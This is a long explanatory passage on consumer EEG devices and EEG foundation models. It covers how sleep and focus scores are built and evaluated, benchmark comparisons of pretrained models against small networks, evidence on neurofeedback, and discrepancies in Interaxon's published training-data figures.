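Much of SleepFM's predictive accuracy comes from the patients' ages. It scored 0.84 for predicting death from any cause, while a simple model using only age, sex, body mass index and race or ethnicity scored 0.79. The sleep recording improved predictions more for neurological conditions than for cancers. Sleep-clinic patients are more likely than most people to be ill, so the scores may differ in the general population.

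SleepFM's results do not transfer easily to headbands. It predicted best when it had all the signals, and heart and breathing sensors helped considerably in predicting heart and lung disease. When Estevan and colleagues adapted SleepFM to stage sleep from Bitbrain's two forehead channels, it reached 82.1% using all the labelled nights. Their own much smaller network reached 86.4% without pretraining. The researchers were testing a competitor to their own method, but the result suggests that a modest amount of data from the right device can be more useful than a huge amount from different equipment.

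Pretraining on sleep recordings can also improve models for tasks unrelated to sleep. In *Pretraining on Sleep Data Improves non-Sleep Biosignal Tasks*, Lehn-Schiøler, Kjær and colleagues (2026) pretrained a version of SleepFM on 432,000 hours of polysomnography and adapted it to eight other tasks, such as finding seizures in EEG and irregular rhythms in heart recordings. The pretrained model did better on all eight than the same network without pretraining. This is encouraging for companies like Interaxon, whose archive probably consists mostly of sleep recordings, although the study used clinical equipment that records many more signals than consumer wearables do.

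A headband company would need to know which users later became ill to train a model that predicts disease, and its archive mostly lacks that information. SleepFM could learn from years of diagnoses because the patients in its training data had slept in a hospital's clinic. The company would have to ask customers for access to their medical records, or recruit patients and follow them for years.

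## Models that score focus, stress and other mental states

Many headsets for daytime use score focus, calm or stress, although developers have no labels for these states as authoritative as the expert labels that sleep-staging models learn from. BrainCo's FocusCalm headband gives its wearer a "focus score", according to Mindwise's *Brain Data Leak Out*. Emotiv advertises earphones that track focus and mental fatigue during work, and the Muse app classifies the wearer's state during meditation as "Active", "Neutral" or "Calm".

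### Scores from brain rhythms

The older way to make a score needs no machine learning. Software takes a few seconds of signal, separates it into frequency bands and calculates the power of each band, which is its average squared voltage. It then combines the powers in a formula. NASA researchers tested a well-known one in the 1990s as a measure of how engaged people were in a task:

engagement = beta / (alpha + theta)

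The reasoning is that alpha and theta tend to be strong when people are relaxed or drowsy, and beta when they are alert. Suppose someone sitting quietly has a theta power of 20 (in squared microvolts), an alpha power of 30 and a beta power of 15. The ratio of beta to alpha plus theta is 15/50, or 0.30. If they then start a hard crossword and alpha falls to 20 and beta rises to 18 while theta stays the same, the ratio becomes 18/40, or 0.45.

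A ratio of 0.45 means little by itself, because skulls, brains and electrode contact differ from person to person. Many apps therefore begin with a calibration, a short recording that serves as the wearer's baseline. If this person's ratio averaged 0.30 during calibration, with a standard deviation of 0.10, then 0.45 is 1.5 standard deviations above their average. An app could display that as 93 out of 100, since it would exceed about 93% of baseline readings if they followed a bell curve. Because the score depends on the baseline, someone who is tense during calibration may score as calm for the rest of the session.

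Interaxon keeps Muse's scoring formula secret. According to *Consumer-Grade Neurofeedback With Mindfulness Meditation* (Treves, 2025), it probably rewards alpha and theta activity, perhaps along with other frequency bands, after software removes muscle and eye artifacts. Early versions of Muse used a word-association task for calibration, while Muse 2 uses a brief meditation.

If that guess is right, the same bands raise Muse's calm score and lower the engagement ratio. A person deeply absorbed in meditation could then score as calm on one formula and unengaged on the other. No formula of this kind can fully avoid such problems, because each band accompanies many states. *The Psychology of Neurofeedback* (Thibault and Raz, 2017) lists studies that link stronger alpha to meditation, working memory, closed eyes and anxiety. It also cites research in which beta was associated with better attention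 in most children but worse attention in patients with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

### Networks trained on tasks

In the newer method, a neural network learns its own combination of features. The developer records volunteers doing tasks that should produce different states, such as easy and hard versions of the n-back test, a memory test in which people watch a series of items and respond when one matches the item shown n steps earlier. Software cuts the recordings into windows and labels each window with its task, and the network learns to predict the label. When a customer puts on the headset, the network estimates how closely their signal resembles those recorded during the hard task, and the app shows the estimate as a score.

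A network can use details that a ratio ignores, such as wave shapes and differences between channels, but it needs far more data. Neurable gathered recordings from roughly 7,000 people over a decade while working to fit its sensors into headphone ear pads, according to Techwalla's *Brain Fitness Tracker Claims vs. Evidence*. A network will also use anything that separates the tasks, including signals that don't come from the brain.

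### The label problem

No laboratory test can establish how focused someone truly is, so developers have to use a substitute, usually the task they assigned, the volunteer's own rating or the volunteer's performance.

Labelling by task is the easiest method, but a volunteer's mind can wander during a hard task, and hard tasks also affect the body. For example, volunteers might clench their jaws slightly during difficult arithmetic, and Muse's rear electrodes, which are close to the jaw muscles, would pick this up as extra beta power. If clenching added 10 to the resting beta power of the person in the crossword example, their ratio would rise from 0.30 to 0.50, which is higher than when they were actually concentrating. A network can likewise learn to treat jaw clenching as focus. It would then rate a customer chewing gum as deeply focused, but would still do well in any test where volunteers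 clenched their jaws during the hard task.

Eye movements can cause a similar error. People tend to blink less when they look closely at something, so a network could detect "focus" largely from missing blinks. Artifact removal only partly fixes this on a headband with four electrodes. A developer can check for these shortcuts by putting separate sensors on the jaw and around the eyes. If those signals predict the label about as well as the EEG does, the model may not be using brain activity at all.

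Self-ratings come closer to what customers care about, which is how they feel. However, asking for a rating interrupts the state being rated, and one person's 7 out of 10 may be another's 5. Volunteers may also report feeling calmer because they expect a session to calm them.

Performance, such as reaction time or the number of errors, is more objective. But it also depends on skill, practice and caution, and someone who finds a test easy can do well without paying full attention.

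A developer could keep only the windows where all three substitutes agree. This gives cleaner labels but leaves out the ambiguous moments that make up much of an ordinary day, so accuracy on the remaining windows would overstate how well the score works in daily use.

### Testing on people the model has never seen

Developers measure accuracy on test data kept out of training. How they choose those data can affect the measured accuracy more than the model's design does. The easiest method is to pool everyone's EEG windows and set aside a random fifth, but then almost everyone in the test set is also in the training set.

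Splitting windows from the same recording between the training and test sets inflates accuracy for two reasons. Windows recorded a few seconds apart are nearly identical, so much of the test data closely matches the training data. Each person's recordings also have recognisable features, such as the exact frequency of their alpha rhythm and the effects of how the headset fits, which the model can use to identify the person.

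In an imaginary study of stress, ten students record themselves in exam week, and the developer labels all their windows "stressed". Ten other students record themselves during the holidays, and the developer labels all their windows "calm". With 100 windows per student and a random split, about 80 of each student's windows go into training and 20 into the test. A network that learns only to recognise the students can get nearly every test window right. On students it has never seen, the same network would do no better than chance (50%), because it has learned nothing about stress.

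The solution is to keep all of a person's windows on the same side of the split, so that the model is tested on people it wasn't trained on. Its accuracy on those people shows how well a score would work for a new customer before any calibration. This is usually lower than accuracy after calibration. Engineers at UT Austin say individual differences in brain activity are an obstacle to scaling up brain–computer interfaces.

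A product that calibrates to each customer can fairly report its accuracy on people it has already recorded, as long as the test data come from a later day. Within one session, the headset stays in the same position and the person has had the same amount of sleep and coffee. A model can rely on these conditions without the developer noticing, and then fail when they change the next day.

### How well the scores work

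General EEG research gives some support to these products. Techwalla describes a 2023 review of 57 studies, with more than 1,000 participants, which found that EEG detects mental fatigue with moderate to good sensitivity. Dense electrode arrays did no better than standard ones, which is mildly encouraging for makers of simple headsets. A separate review of 83 studies concluded that machine learning can consistently distinguish levels of mental workload.

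Sensitivity is the share of tired periods that a detector catches. It doesn't measure false alarms. If a detector catches 80% of tired periods and wrongly flags 20% of alert ones, and its wearer is tired for a tenth of the day, it would give 8 correct warnings and 18 false ones in 100 periods. Fewer than a third of its warnings would be right.

One of the reviews that Techwalla describes also found that models were significantly worse at classifying workload when people were multitasking than when they did a single task. The drop was clearest when researchers used objective task measures of workload instead of self-ratings. Multitasking is normal in an office, so a good result in a quiet laboratory may be weak evidence that a score is accurate during a working day.

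The companies' own claims are stronger. Neurable says that current wearables can "reliably measure" focus, cognitive fatigue and mental workload. General research makes this plausible, but it cannot validate a particular company's formula on its particular headset. Independent researchers would need to test that combination on new people during ordinary activities. *AI-powered military neurotech* (Sternstein, 2026) reports that the US Air Force is paying for a $1.2 million project with Neurable to study whether the headphones can track service members' cognitive fitness, so the Air Force evidently considers the question unsettled.

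### What customers' recordings could add

Customers' apps record events that could stand in for laboratory tasks as a source of weak labels, which are easy to collect and often wrong but can still be useful in large numbers. Neurable's app has a concentration game and a place for notes about what worked in each session, and Emotiv's has an n-back game. A game score is a performance label, and a note that a session went badly is a self-report. The time of day is also a rough guide to how sleepy a person is likely to be.

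Other labels could come from outside the headset. *Beyond neural data* (Magee, Ienca and Farahany, 2024) reviewed the privacy policies of 17 brands of brain–computer interfaces, virtual and augmented reality headsets and fitness wearables. All but one allowed the company to collect contextual data such as location, social media information and app usage. A developer could use such data to label EEG by whether the wearer was writing a report or scrolling through videos. The policies do not show that any company trains a model this way.

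A network can learn from weak labels if it has enough examples and the labelling mistakes are random, but its accuracy becomes hard to measure. Suppose that app events label a moment correctly as "focused" or "unfocused" 70% of the time. A perfect model would agree with only 70% of these labels, and one that was right 90% of the time would agree with 66% (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3). The developer would need a smaller set of carefully labelled recordings to tell the two models apart.

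More data does not fix systematic errors. If most customers tense their jaws during the concentration game, a million sessions will train the network to detect jaw tension more reliably. Using the app's existing focus score as a label would be no better, because the new model would mainly learn to imitate the old formula.

Repeated sessions are probably the greater advantage. With dozens of recordings from one customer, a developer can replace a one-minute calibration with a baseline built over weeks. They can also train a model to be robust to day-to-day changes in headset fit, and test it on days left out of training.

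### Measuring a state and improving it

Many of these products are also sold as a way to improve the state they score. They use neurofeedback, in which people see or hear a signal derived from their own brain activity and try to change it. Muse, for instance, changes sounds such as ocean waves according to how calm its software rates the meditator. Whether this works is a separate question from whether the score is accurate, so a customer feeling better after using a headset does not show that its score was right.

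The best test of neurofeedback compares it with a sham version, in which participants unknowingly receive feedback from an unrelated signal, such as a recording of someone else's brain activity. In a double-blind trial, the experimenters don't know who is getting the sham either. In *Brain Training*, the neuroscientist Robert Thibault says he and his colleagues went through thousands of neurofeedback papers and found only nine double-blind studies with an adequate control group. Another two rigorous experiments followed, bringing the total to 11. Techwalla gives the same total and reports that sham feedback worked as well as real feedback in ten of the studies.

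Thibault and Raz found only one double-blind, sham-controlled experiment in which real feedback gave a better clinical result than sham feedback. Its participants were recovering from strokes and also had more than a dozen hour-long physiotherapy sessions.

*Neurofeedback or Neuroplacebo?* (Thibault, Lifshitz and Raz, 2017) describes one of the more careful trials, which treated insomnia. Participants had 12 sessions of real feedback and 12 of sham feedback, with the two sets three months apart and in either order. They felt similarly better after both, but polysomnography showed no improvement in their sleep after either. The result is a warning to anyone who plans to train a model on self-ratings, since these can improve when measured sleep does not.

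Supporters of neurofeedback argue that many sham-controlled trials were unfair tests. *The Fallacy of Sham-Controlled Neurofeedback Trials* (2018) examined six trials for ADHD and found that participants had not learned to control their EEG in any of them. It attributes this to training methods that broke the basic rules of learning through reward. The objection is reasonable for those six trials, but it does not explain the insomnia result, because the insomnia participants learned to strengthen the target signal and still slept no better.

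The most direct evidence on consumer devices is Treves's meta-analysis of 16 randomised trials with 763 participants. Eleven of the trials used Muse, and most of the 16 compared the device with an ordinary meditation app. Psychological distress fell slightly more with neurofeedback, by 0.16 standard deviations. This means about 56% of the neurofeedback group would end up less distressed than the average person in the comparison group. There was no evidence that neurofeedback improved mindfulness, cognition or physical health.

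Even the small drop in distress may be a placebo effect, since people can tell whether they are wearing a headband. The trials also found no sign that participants had changed the brain activity they were trying to control. A much smaller experiment tested training to lower the ratio of theta to beta, which several studies link to self-control of attention. Van Son, van der Does and colleagues (2020), in *EEG Theta/Beta Ratio Neurofeedback Training in Healthy Females*, divided 12 women into three groups, one of which received only sham feedback, and found no evidence that the training affected the ratio.

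### Why these devices do not read thoughts

Consumer EEG devices do not read specific thoughts. EEG can reveal some reactions when a researcher knows exactly what a person is looking at. Magee and colleagues cite work that used EEG to tell whether something was familiar to the viewer. Identifying the words someone is thinking is much harder.

Decoding works best when researchers know which words a person is hearing, reading or saying at each moment. Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain (2026), in *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, summarise several earlier experiments, including these:

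| What the person did | What the model had to choose | Correct | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read aloud, for 175 hours in total | The right segment out of 512 | 48.5% | 0.2% |
| Silently read a word | The right word out of five | 30–40% | 20% |
| Said a word in their head | The right word out of five | About 20% | 20% |

The reading-aloud result is impressive, but it came from one person's recordings, and speaking also moves the face and jaw. Accuracy fell sharply when researchers used only about three hours of data. The two five-word experiments came from the same study, in which researchers tried many decoding methods on silent speech and got essentially no results above chance.

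Marquardt and colleagues then ran a larger test of silent reading. One volunteer read about 240,000 words of Sherlock Holmes stories over 49 hours, one word at a time, while wearing 19 dry electrodes. The researchers changed the font, size and colour with every word to make it harder for a model to rely on a word's appearance. They trained a network to match each short stretch of EEG with a language model's numerical description of the word on the screen.

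The network put the correct word among its top ten guesses more often than chance, even for fairly rare words. Its accuracy rose by a similar amount each time the data doubled, with no sign of levelling off. This is good evidence that EEG contains some information about individual words. However, the network was tested on one person whose data it had already been trained on, and it was given the time at which each word appeared. Removing the electrodes over the visual areas at the back of the head cut its advantage over chance by about a third, and Muse has no electrodes there.

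Brain implants have done much better, and researchers have used them to decode imagined sentences in real time from a vocabulary of 125,000 words. EEG is held back by its weak signal and by an extreme form of the label problem. To train a decoder of private thoughts, a developer would need recordings matched with transcripts of what each person was thinking. Tens of millions of hours of customers' EEG do not include those transcripts, and nobody can produce them without already having the decoder. A company could get properly timed labels by asking customers to read or listen to text while wearing a headset, but a model trained on them would learn to recognise words that people see or hear. It is still unknown whether that model would work on words that people only think.

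## How EEG foundation models are trained and how well they work

Foundation models are meant to reduce the need for labels, which are expensive for sleep staging and unreliable for mental states. *EEG-FM-Compass* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys 55 of these models, about two-thirds of them from 2025 or 2026. More than four-fifths use a transformer, the type of neural network used in chatbots.

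LaBraM (Large Brain Model) dates from 2024, which is old for this field, but later models reuse much of its method. Researchers also still compare new models with it, as in *MAGE* (2026).

### How LaBraM learns

In *Large Brain Model for Learning Generic Representations with Tremendous EEG Data*, Jiang, Zhao and Lu (2024) pretrained LaBraM on about 2,500 hours of EEG from around 20 datasets. They first trained a tokenizer, a network that turns each second of signal into a code, and then trained the main network to predict codes hidden from it.

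The software cuts each channel into one-second patches of 200 samples, so a 30-second window from Muse's four channels would contain 120 patches.

The tokenizer converts each patch into a list of numbers, then finds the most similar list in a codebook, a table of lists that represent typical patches. The position of that list in the table becomes the patch's code, so patches with similar waveforms tend to get the same code.

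The codebook is learned together with the tokenizer and a second network, the decoder, which tries to recover the strength and timing of each frequency in the original patches from the codes. Training adjusts all three to reduce the error, so the codes come to preserve as much of this information as they can. Jiang and colleagues first trained the decoder to recover the voltages themselves, but the training did not converge, which they attribute to the noise and irregularity of EEG.

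In the second stage, the software hides half the patches and puts the same placeholder in each gap. The transformer receives the visible patches and gives, for each gap, a probability for every code in the codebook. It can draw on any visible patch, including the same electrode a second earlier and other electrodes at the same moment. The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is

L = −Σ log p(vᵢ | visible patches)

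where the sum runs over the hidden patches and vᵢ is the code that the tokenizer gave to patch i.

Suppose a two-second recording has two channels, which makes four one-second patches, and the codebook has only four codes, A to D. The software hides two patches whose codes are B and D. An untrained network might give every code a probability of 0.25, for a loss of −ln 0.25 − ln 0.25 = 2.77. After some training, it gives B a probability of 0.7 in the first gap and D a probability of 0.4 in the second, and the loss falls to 0.36 + 0.92 = 1.27. Confident mistakes add the most to the loss. If the network gave D a probability of only 0.01, that patch alone would add 4.61.

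The software then hides the patches that were visible and reveals the ones that were hidden, and it adds the second loss to the first. Each run of the tokenizer therefore provides two training exercises.

Jiang and colleagues trained three versions of their model, with 5.8 million, 46 million and 369 million parameters. Only the smallest is publicly available, so other researchers test that one.

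### Predicting voltages and comparing copies

Other models skip the codes and reconstruct the signal directly. El Ouahidi, Lys and colleagues (2025) pretrained REVE, the largest effort of this kind, on 61,415 hours of EEG from 24,274 people. The recordings came from 92 datasets and were mostly clinical.

REVE predicts the voltages in the hidden patches, and its loss is the average absolute difference between the predicted and actual values. Many models square the differences instead, which gives more weight to large errors. If two errors are 1 and 10, for example, the larger makes up 91% of their total, but 99% once both are squared. El Ouahidi and colleagues chose absolute differences because the largest errors in EEG often come from noise.

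They also hid whole blocks of neighbouring patches. Nearby electrodes record much the same activity, so a model can often fill in a single missing patch by copying its neighbours, which teaches it little.

*BrainCodes* (Avramidis, Tashev and Emmanouilidou, 2026) argues that reconstruction has another weakness. The slow background activity in EEG is much stronger than most of its rhythms, so a model can reduce its error substantially by reproducing the background, even if it misses the weaker rhythms that a later task depends on.

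Their own model, BrainCodes, learns to predict codes as LaBraM does, but it also trains on a second task. The software adds an artificial burst of waves to the signals from a group of neighbouring electrodes, and the model has to estimate the burst's frequency and duration and identify the affected channels. This task seems to help, since BrainCodes's balanced accuracy for sleep staging from in-ear electrodes fell from 52.5% to 44.4% without it.

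Contrastive learning avoids reconstruction altogether. SimCLR, the method that Bitbrain's researchers used for sleep staging, is an example. For each altered copy of a stretch of EEG, its loss is

L = −log [exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + Σ exp(s⁻))]

where s⁺ is the copy's similarity to the other copy of the same stretch and each s⁻ is its similarity to a copy of a different stretch. If the match scores 2 and two other copies score 0, the fraction is 7.39/9.39 and the loss is 0.24. If all three score the same, the loss is 1.10.

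A contrastive model never has to reproduce noise, but it learns to ignore whatever the alterations change. For instance, if the software changed the strength of the slow waves in each copy, the model would learn to ignore a feature that matters for recognising deep sleep.

None of these methods is clearly the best. When Liu and colleagues ranked open models by their results, those that reconstruct the raw signal ranked from 1st to 15th, and those that use codes ranked from 9th to 20th. The choice of data and the design of the network probably matter at least as much as the method.

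### Fitting one model to different headsets

A transformer can process any number of patches, so in principle the same model can accept four channels or 64. But the input must also include where each patch was recorded, because the same wave can mean different things on the forehead and at the back of the head.

During training, LaBraM learns a list of numbers for each standard electrode name. For example, it adds the list for AF7 to its representation of every patch from that electrode. It adds another learned list to mark the patch's position in time. This method is simple, but it limits the model to a fixed set of names, which may not include one for an electrode inside the ear.

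REVE uses each electrode's three-dimensional coordinates instead. It converts the coordinates and the time into sine and cosine values, so electrodes that are close together get similar values. This also lets it represent electrode positions that were not in its training data. Pretraining added small random shifts to the coordinates to imitate different head sizes and imperfect placement.

BrainCodes uses only the distance and direction from one electrode to another. Avramidis and colleagues pretrained it on 128-channel recordings but used a different selection of channels each time, so the model was trained on many layouts.

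A model that accepts an electrode layout may still perform poorly with it. In *OmniEEG-Bench*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten foundation models with random channels blanked out. Accuracy declined gradually on most tasks, and most models were close to chance with 60% to 80% of the channels missing. A Muse headband has four channels, 81% fewer than a 21-channel clinical layout.

That comparison is too pessimistic because a headband always records from the same channels, so a developer can fine-tune the model for them. Avramidis and colleagues fine-tuned BrainCodes on sets of four electrodes from three laboratory and clinical datasets, and it kept 91% of its balanced accuracy on average. But those electrodes were spread evenly over the head, while Muse's are all on the forehead and behind the ears.

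The effect of using fewer electrodes also depends on the task. Seizure detection worked as well with four electrodes as with 29. Balanced accuracy in distinguishing four kinds of imagined movement fell from 66% with 64 electrodes to 55% with four and 26% with one (chance is 25%).

### Fine-tuning and linear probing

Developers can adapt a pretrained model to a task in two main ways. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the model's values using labelled examples, while linear probing freezes the model and trains only a simple classifier on its output. BrainCodes, for instance, can summarise a recording with 128 numbers per channel. A linear probe that sorts four-channel recordings into five categories would then have about 2,600 values to train, compared with 1.9 million in the model's main network.

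Linear probing is the stricter test of pretraining, because the frozen model cannot learn anything new about the task. It would also be convenient for a company, which could run one model on every recording and attach a small classifier for each feature in its app.

Most current models need full fine-tuning. El Ouahidi and colleagues report that balanced accuracy on the dataset of imagined movements rose from 37% with LaBraM frozen to 62% after fine-tuning, and from 54% to 65% for REVE. In Liu and colleagues' larger comparison, full fine-tuning was significantly better for nine of the 12 models.

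A good result after fine-tuning does not show that pretraining helped, since the network might have done as well starting from random weights. El Ouahidi and colleagues also tested this, and found that REVE scored 54% without pretraining, about 11 percentage points lower than with it. CBraMod, a smaller model pretrained on clinical EEG, improved only from 62% to 64% with pretraining.

EEGNet, a much smaller network from 2018 with no pretraining, scored 58% on the same task, so part of REVE's gain only brought it level with EEGNet.

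### When pretrained models beat small networks

Liu and colleagues compared 12 open foundation models with eight specialist methods on 13 datasets. Seven of the specialists were neural networks trained from scratch, and the eighth was a traditional method chosen to suit each task. In one set of tests, the models were trained on data from some people and tested on data from others. In the other, they were trained on a small amount of one person's data and tested on the rest.

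The table gives the highest balanced accuracy in each group for five of the datasets, with full fine-tuning of the pretrained models.

| Task | New people: specialist | New people: pretrained | Same person: specialist | Same person: pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined movement | 46.8% | 53.0% | 60.6% | 50.3% |
| Sleep staging | 78.7% | 72.3% | 64.8% | 66.0% |
| Mental arithmetic or rest | 74.1% | 72.6% | 95.6% | 86.1% |
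| Seizure detection | 80.2% | 78.1% | 91.6% | 88.5% |
| Emotion | 53.4% | 53.6% | 55.7% | 55.9% |

On imagined movement, pretraining helped when the model had to work on new people, but a traditional method did much better when some of the person's own data was available. Specialist models also did clearly better on mental arithmetic after training on the same person, and on sleep staging for new people. These tasks are close to the ones that headset and headband makers care about.

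CBraMod had the best average rank across all the tests, but its lead over EEGNet, which came second, was not statistically significant. EEGNet has about 2,000 parameters, compared with CBraMod's 4 million. Some models had been pretrained on some of the test datasets, which could have given them an advantage, but excluding those datasets did not change the order of the leading models.

Small networks also need much less computation. EEGPT, one of the larger models in the comparison, needs about 1,000 times as much as EEGNet for the same recording, which is a serious drawback for software that has to run on a phone all night.

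OmniEEG-Bench is more favourable to foundation models. Lu and colleagues tested ten of them on 58 tasks from 54 datasets, mostly on people who were not in the training data. After full fine-tuning, nine of the ten ranked above EEGNet on average, and seven ranked above EEGConformer, a somewhat larger specialist network. With linear probing, only five ranked above EEGConformer.

The two benchmarks disagree less than their headline results suggest. Lu and colleagues used only two specialist networks for comparison and focused on new people, the setting in which Liu and colleagues found foundation models and specialists about even. Most of the specialists' wins in Liu and colleagues' benchmark came when training used one person's data. Headset makers face both situations because they have both new and regular customers.

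The results for individual people don't necessarily contradict Bitbrain's finding that pretraining helps most when labels are scarce. Bitbrain counted about ten labelled nights, or thousands of windows, as scarce, while some of Liu and colleagues' tests had fewer than 30 examples per category. Bitbrain had also pretrained its network on data from the same headband and for the same task.

It is also unclear whether larger models perform better. Lu and colleagues found that models with more parameters tended to rank higher with linear probing. Liu and colleagues found no clear relationship, and the six foundation models that did best in their tests all had fewer than 6 million parameters.

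### Tests on Muse and in-ear recordings

Nearly all of these results come from laboratory or clinical equipment. Avramidis and colleagues say that their October 2026 tests are the first systematic evaluation of EEG foundation models on consumer-grade devices. They fine-tuned BrainCodes and four other models on three small datasets:

- Muse recordings of 19 people imagining movements, in three categories
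- Muse recordings of four people in three mental states
- overnight recordings of ten people from four in-ear channels, with sleep stages in six categories

Every test used people who were not in the training data. The table gives balanced accuracy and includes the standard deviation for the mental-state test because accuracy on it varied so much.

| Model | Muse, imagined movement | Muse, mental state | In-ear, sleep staging |
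|---|---|---|---|
| BrainCodes | 58.9% | 81.6% ± 9.6 | 52.5% |
| CBraMod | 50.8% | 80.8% ± 18.1 | 39.9% |
| LaBraM | 47.2% | 82.5% ± 14.5 | 41.1% |
| REVE | 44.9% | 71.7% ± 21.8 | 41.8% |
| CSBrain | 44.5% | 70.8% ± 21.4 | 36.6% |
| Chance | 33.3% | 33.3% | 16.7% |

BrainCodes was clearly ahead on imagined movement, by eight percentage points, and on sleep staging, by nearly 11. The models tied on the mental-state test, which had only 296 four-second samples. Each model's results on that test varied more from person to person than the average scores differed between models. The high mental-state scores are therefore weak evidence that any of them could recognise a new customer's mental state.

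The result for imagined movement is surprisingly good, given that the brain activity involved is strongest towards the top of the head, where the Muse headband has no electrodes. The models may have picked up a faint trace of this activity, but they may also have picked up slight eye movements or facial tension as people imagined each movement. It isn't possible to tell from the scores which explanation is right.

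A score of 52.5% is too low for a sleep-staging product. It is low partly because the models scored each 30-second window alone, without the neighbouring windows that dedicated staging models use. The test is more useful for comparing the models than for estimating how well earbuds can stage sleep.

The comparison is limited because BrainCodes's developers ran it with the training settings they had chosen for BrainCodes, which may not have suited the other models. They also left out specialist networks such as EEGNet, so the table does not show whether any of the five models is better than a small network trained from scratch on data from the same headband.

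### What this means for models pretrained on clinical EEG

REVE and CBraMod were pretrained mostly on clinical recordings with many more channels than a headband or earbuds provide. Both can process recordings from these devices, but their pretraining seems to transfer poorly. When Avramidis and colleagues kept BrainCodes's tokenizer but started its main network from random values, the model reached 42.9% on in-ear sleep staging, slightly more than any of the four pretrained models they compared it with.

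A lack of few-channel recordings cannot be the whole explanation, because BrainCodes had none either. Its main network was trained on about 820 hours of 128-channel EEG from children and adolescents, and its ready-made tokenizer was trained on a separate collection. Pretraining the main network still raised its in-ear score from 42.9% to 52.5%. Training on varying sets of channels and the artificial-burst task probably helped, so a developer without a consumer archive may be able to get further with better training methods.

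Consumer recordings could still add information that these methods do not, such as the noise of dry electrodes and their exact positions on a particular device. None of the five models was pretrained on a large collection of such recordings, so the tests don't measure how much that would help. To find out, a headband maker could pretrain one network on clinical EEG and an identical one on the same number of hours of EEG from its customers, then fine-tune both on the same labelled overnight recordings.

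## The foundation models that consumer EEG companies have announced

Interaxon could run that experiment itself, because it has the recordings and has already trained a foundation model on some of them. Press reports on the Science investigation name one other consumer company with such a model, Emotiv. Both companies have said far more about what their models are for than about how they built them or how well the models work.

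### How much data Interaxon trained on

Interaxon calls its model the Foundational Brain Model, and published figures for its training data vary widely. Muse introduced the model in March 2025, along with the Athena headband, as "trained on over 80,000 sessions" from its database. In June, Muse said that a collection of more than 1 billion minutes "underpins" the model, which could mean that the company trained it on all of these recordings or only some. IEEE Spectrum then reported that the training data came to over a billion minutes. By October, Interaxon was also saying this, in *Sleep, by Design*, an announcement of new sleep features. A far smaller figure emerged from Science's investigation a year later.

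| Date | Who gave the figure | What it describes | In hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The company | Over 80,000 sessions used for training | Not stated |
| June 2025 | The company | Over 1 billion minutes that "underpin" the model | 16.7 million |
| Mid-2025 | IEEE Spectrum | Over 1 billion minutes used for training | 16.7 million |
| October 2025 | The company | Over 1 billion minutes used for training | 16.7 million |
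| November 2026 | Science, as reported by Bradbury | Recordings used for training | About 50,000 |

According to 許, Interaxon acknowledged having used about 50,000 hours of data so far. That is 3 million minutes, or 0.3% of a billion minutes, so the two figures cannot both be right about the same model. The smaller one is more credible. Interaxon has a reason to give a low number while it is under investigation, as it does to give a high one when selling headbands, but 50,000 hours also fits its original figure of 80,000 sessions.

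If those sessions averaged 37.5 minutes, they would total 50,000 hours. That average is plausible for a mix of short meditations and full nights. If meditations averaged 14 minutes and nights 457, as in Banville and colleagues' 2024 datasets, about one session in 19 would be a night's sleep, and sleep would make up roughly two-thirds of the hours. The link between the two totals is only an inference, since none of the reports connects them. "Over 80,000" is also a minimum, and Interaxon may have retrained the model since March 2025.

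The billion minutes is probably the size of the whole collection, which Muse seems to have confused with the training set in its marketing. Muse also describes Enso, its AI coach, as "trained on over 1 billion minutes of brain data". Enso gives advice in plain language, so the company may be using the phrase loosely.

Even 50,000 hours is a lot for the field, 20 times what LaBraM used and a little less than REVE's 61,415. However, Muse records only four channels. If REVE's recordings averaged 19 channels, they would contain nearly six times as much signal.

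### What Interaxon has disclosed about the design

Interaxon describes its Foundational Brain Model as a transformer. The most specific account of its training methods is the abstract of a talk, *Neural Representation Learning in the Wild*. In it, Abou Jaoude, Aimone and colleagues, all at Interaxon, say they combine transformers with "participant-level contrastive learning". The abstract does not name the model, but it mentions the newly released headband with fNIRS, so it probably describes the same line of work.

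SimCLR, the contrastive method that Bitbrain's researchers used, makes each matching pair by altering one stretch of EEG in two ways. The term "participant-level" suggests that Interaxon instead pairs two different stretches from the same person. *Subject-Aware Contrastive Learning for EEG Foundation Models* describes a method of this kind, drawing pairs from different parts of a session and from different sessions. Such a method suits a headband company well because customers record under their own accounts, so the company already knows which sessions come from the same person and needs no expert to label them.

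A network trained this way learns what stays the same about a person across sessions, which should help with estimating traits such as brain age. But it may also learn to ignore changes in the person's state. If a stretch of deep sleep is paired with one from an afternoon meditation, the loss falls when the network represents them similarly, although a sleep-staging model has to tell them apart. A developer can reduce this problem by pairing only stretches from the same state or by adding a second training task. Interaxon does not explain in the abstract how it chooses its pairs.

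Muse also calls the training data "multimodal" and lists EEG, blood oxygen and fNIRS among the signals that the system interprets. fNIRS (functional near-infrared spectroscopy) shines light through the forehead to estimate changes in oxygen levels in the front of the brain. The Athena was the company's first headband with fNIRS, and it went on sale after the company had collected its billion minutes of recordings, so nearly all of those recordings must lack fNIRS. Interaxon announced the model together with the Athena, so the original version probably learned very little from fNIRS.

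The announcements leave out the number of parameters, the rules for discarding noisy recordings and the number of people in the training data. The number of people matters most, because fifty thousand hours could be one night from each of about 6,600 customers or a year of nights from 18. A model trained on the larger group would learn far more about how people differ.

### What Interaxon says the model can do

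Most of the uses that Interaxon has announced have little or no public evidence behind them.

| Claimed use | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Scoring sleep stages as well as experts do | Good results for the headband's staging algorithm, but none that identify the foundation model |
| Timing sounds and alarms during sleep | The company's own beta results for the sounds |
| Grouping people by patterns that may reflect cognitive resilience or early decline | No results for the model, but a related study of age |
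| Spotting anomalies during recovery that may point to neurological problems | No results given |
| Interpreting brain states in real time from several sensors | No results given |
| Passing brain data to language models | An AI coach is on sale, but the company gives no test of the connection |

Sleep staging has the best evidence, but that evidence is for an older model. Muse attributes the headband's staging to a model that Interaxon trained on labelled Muse nights and published in 2023, and doesn't mention the foundation model. The older model's kappa was about 0.78 on its 41 test nights. Interaxon could run the foundation model on the same nights and publish both scores. Any gain would probably be small because human scorers also disagree with each other, so comparing the models on noisy nights, or with only ten labelled nights for training, would be more informative.

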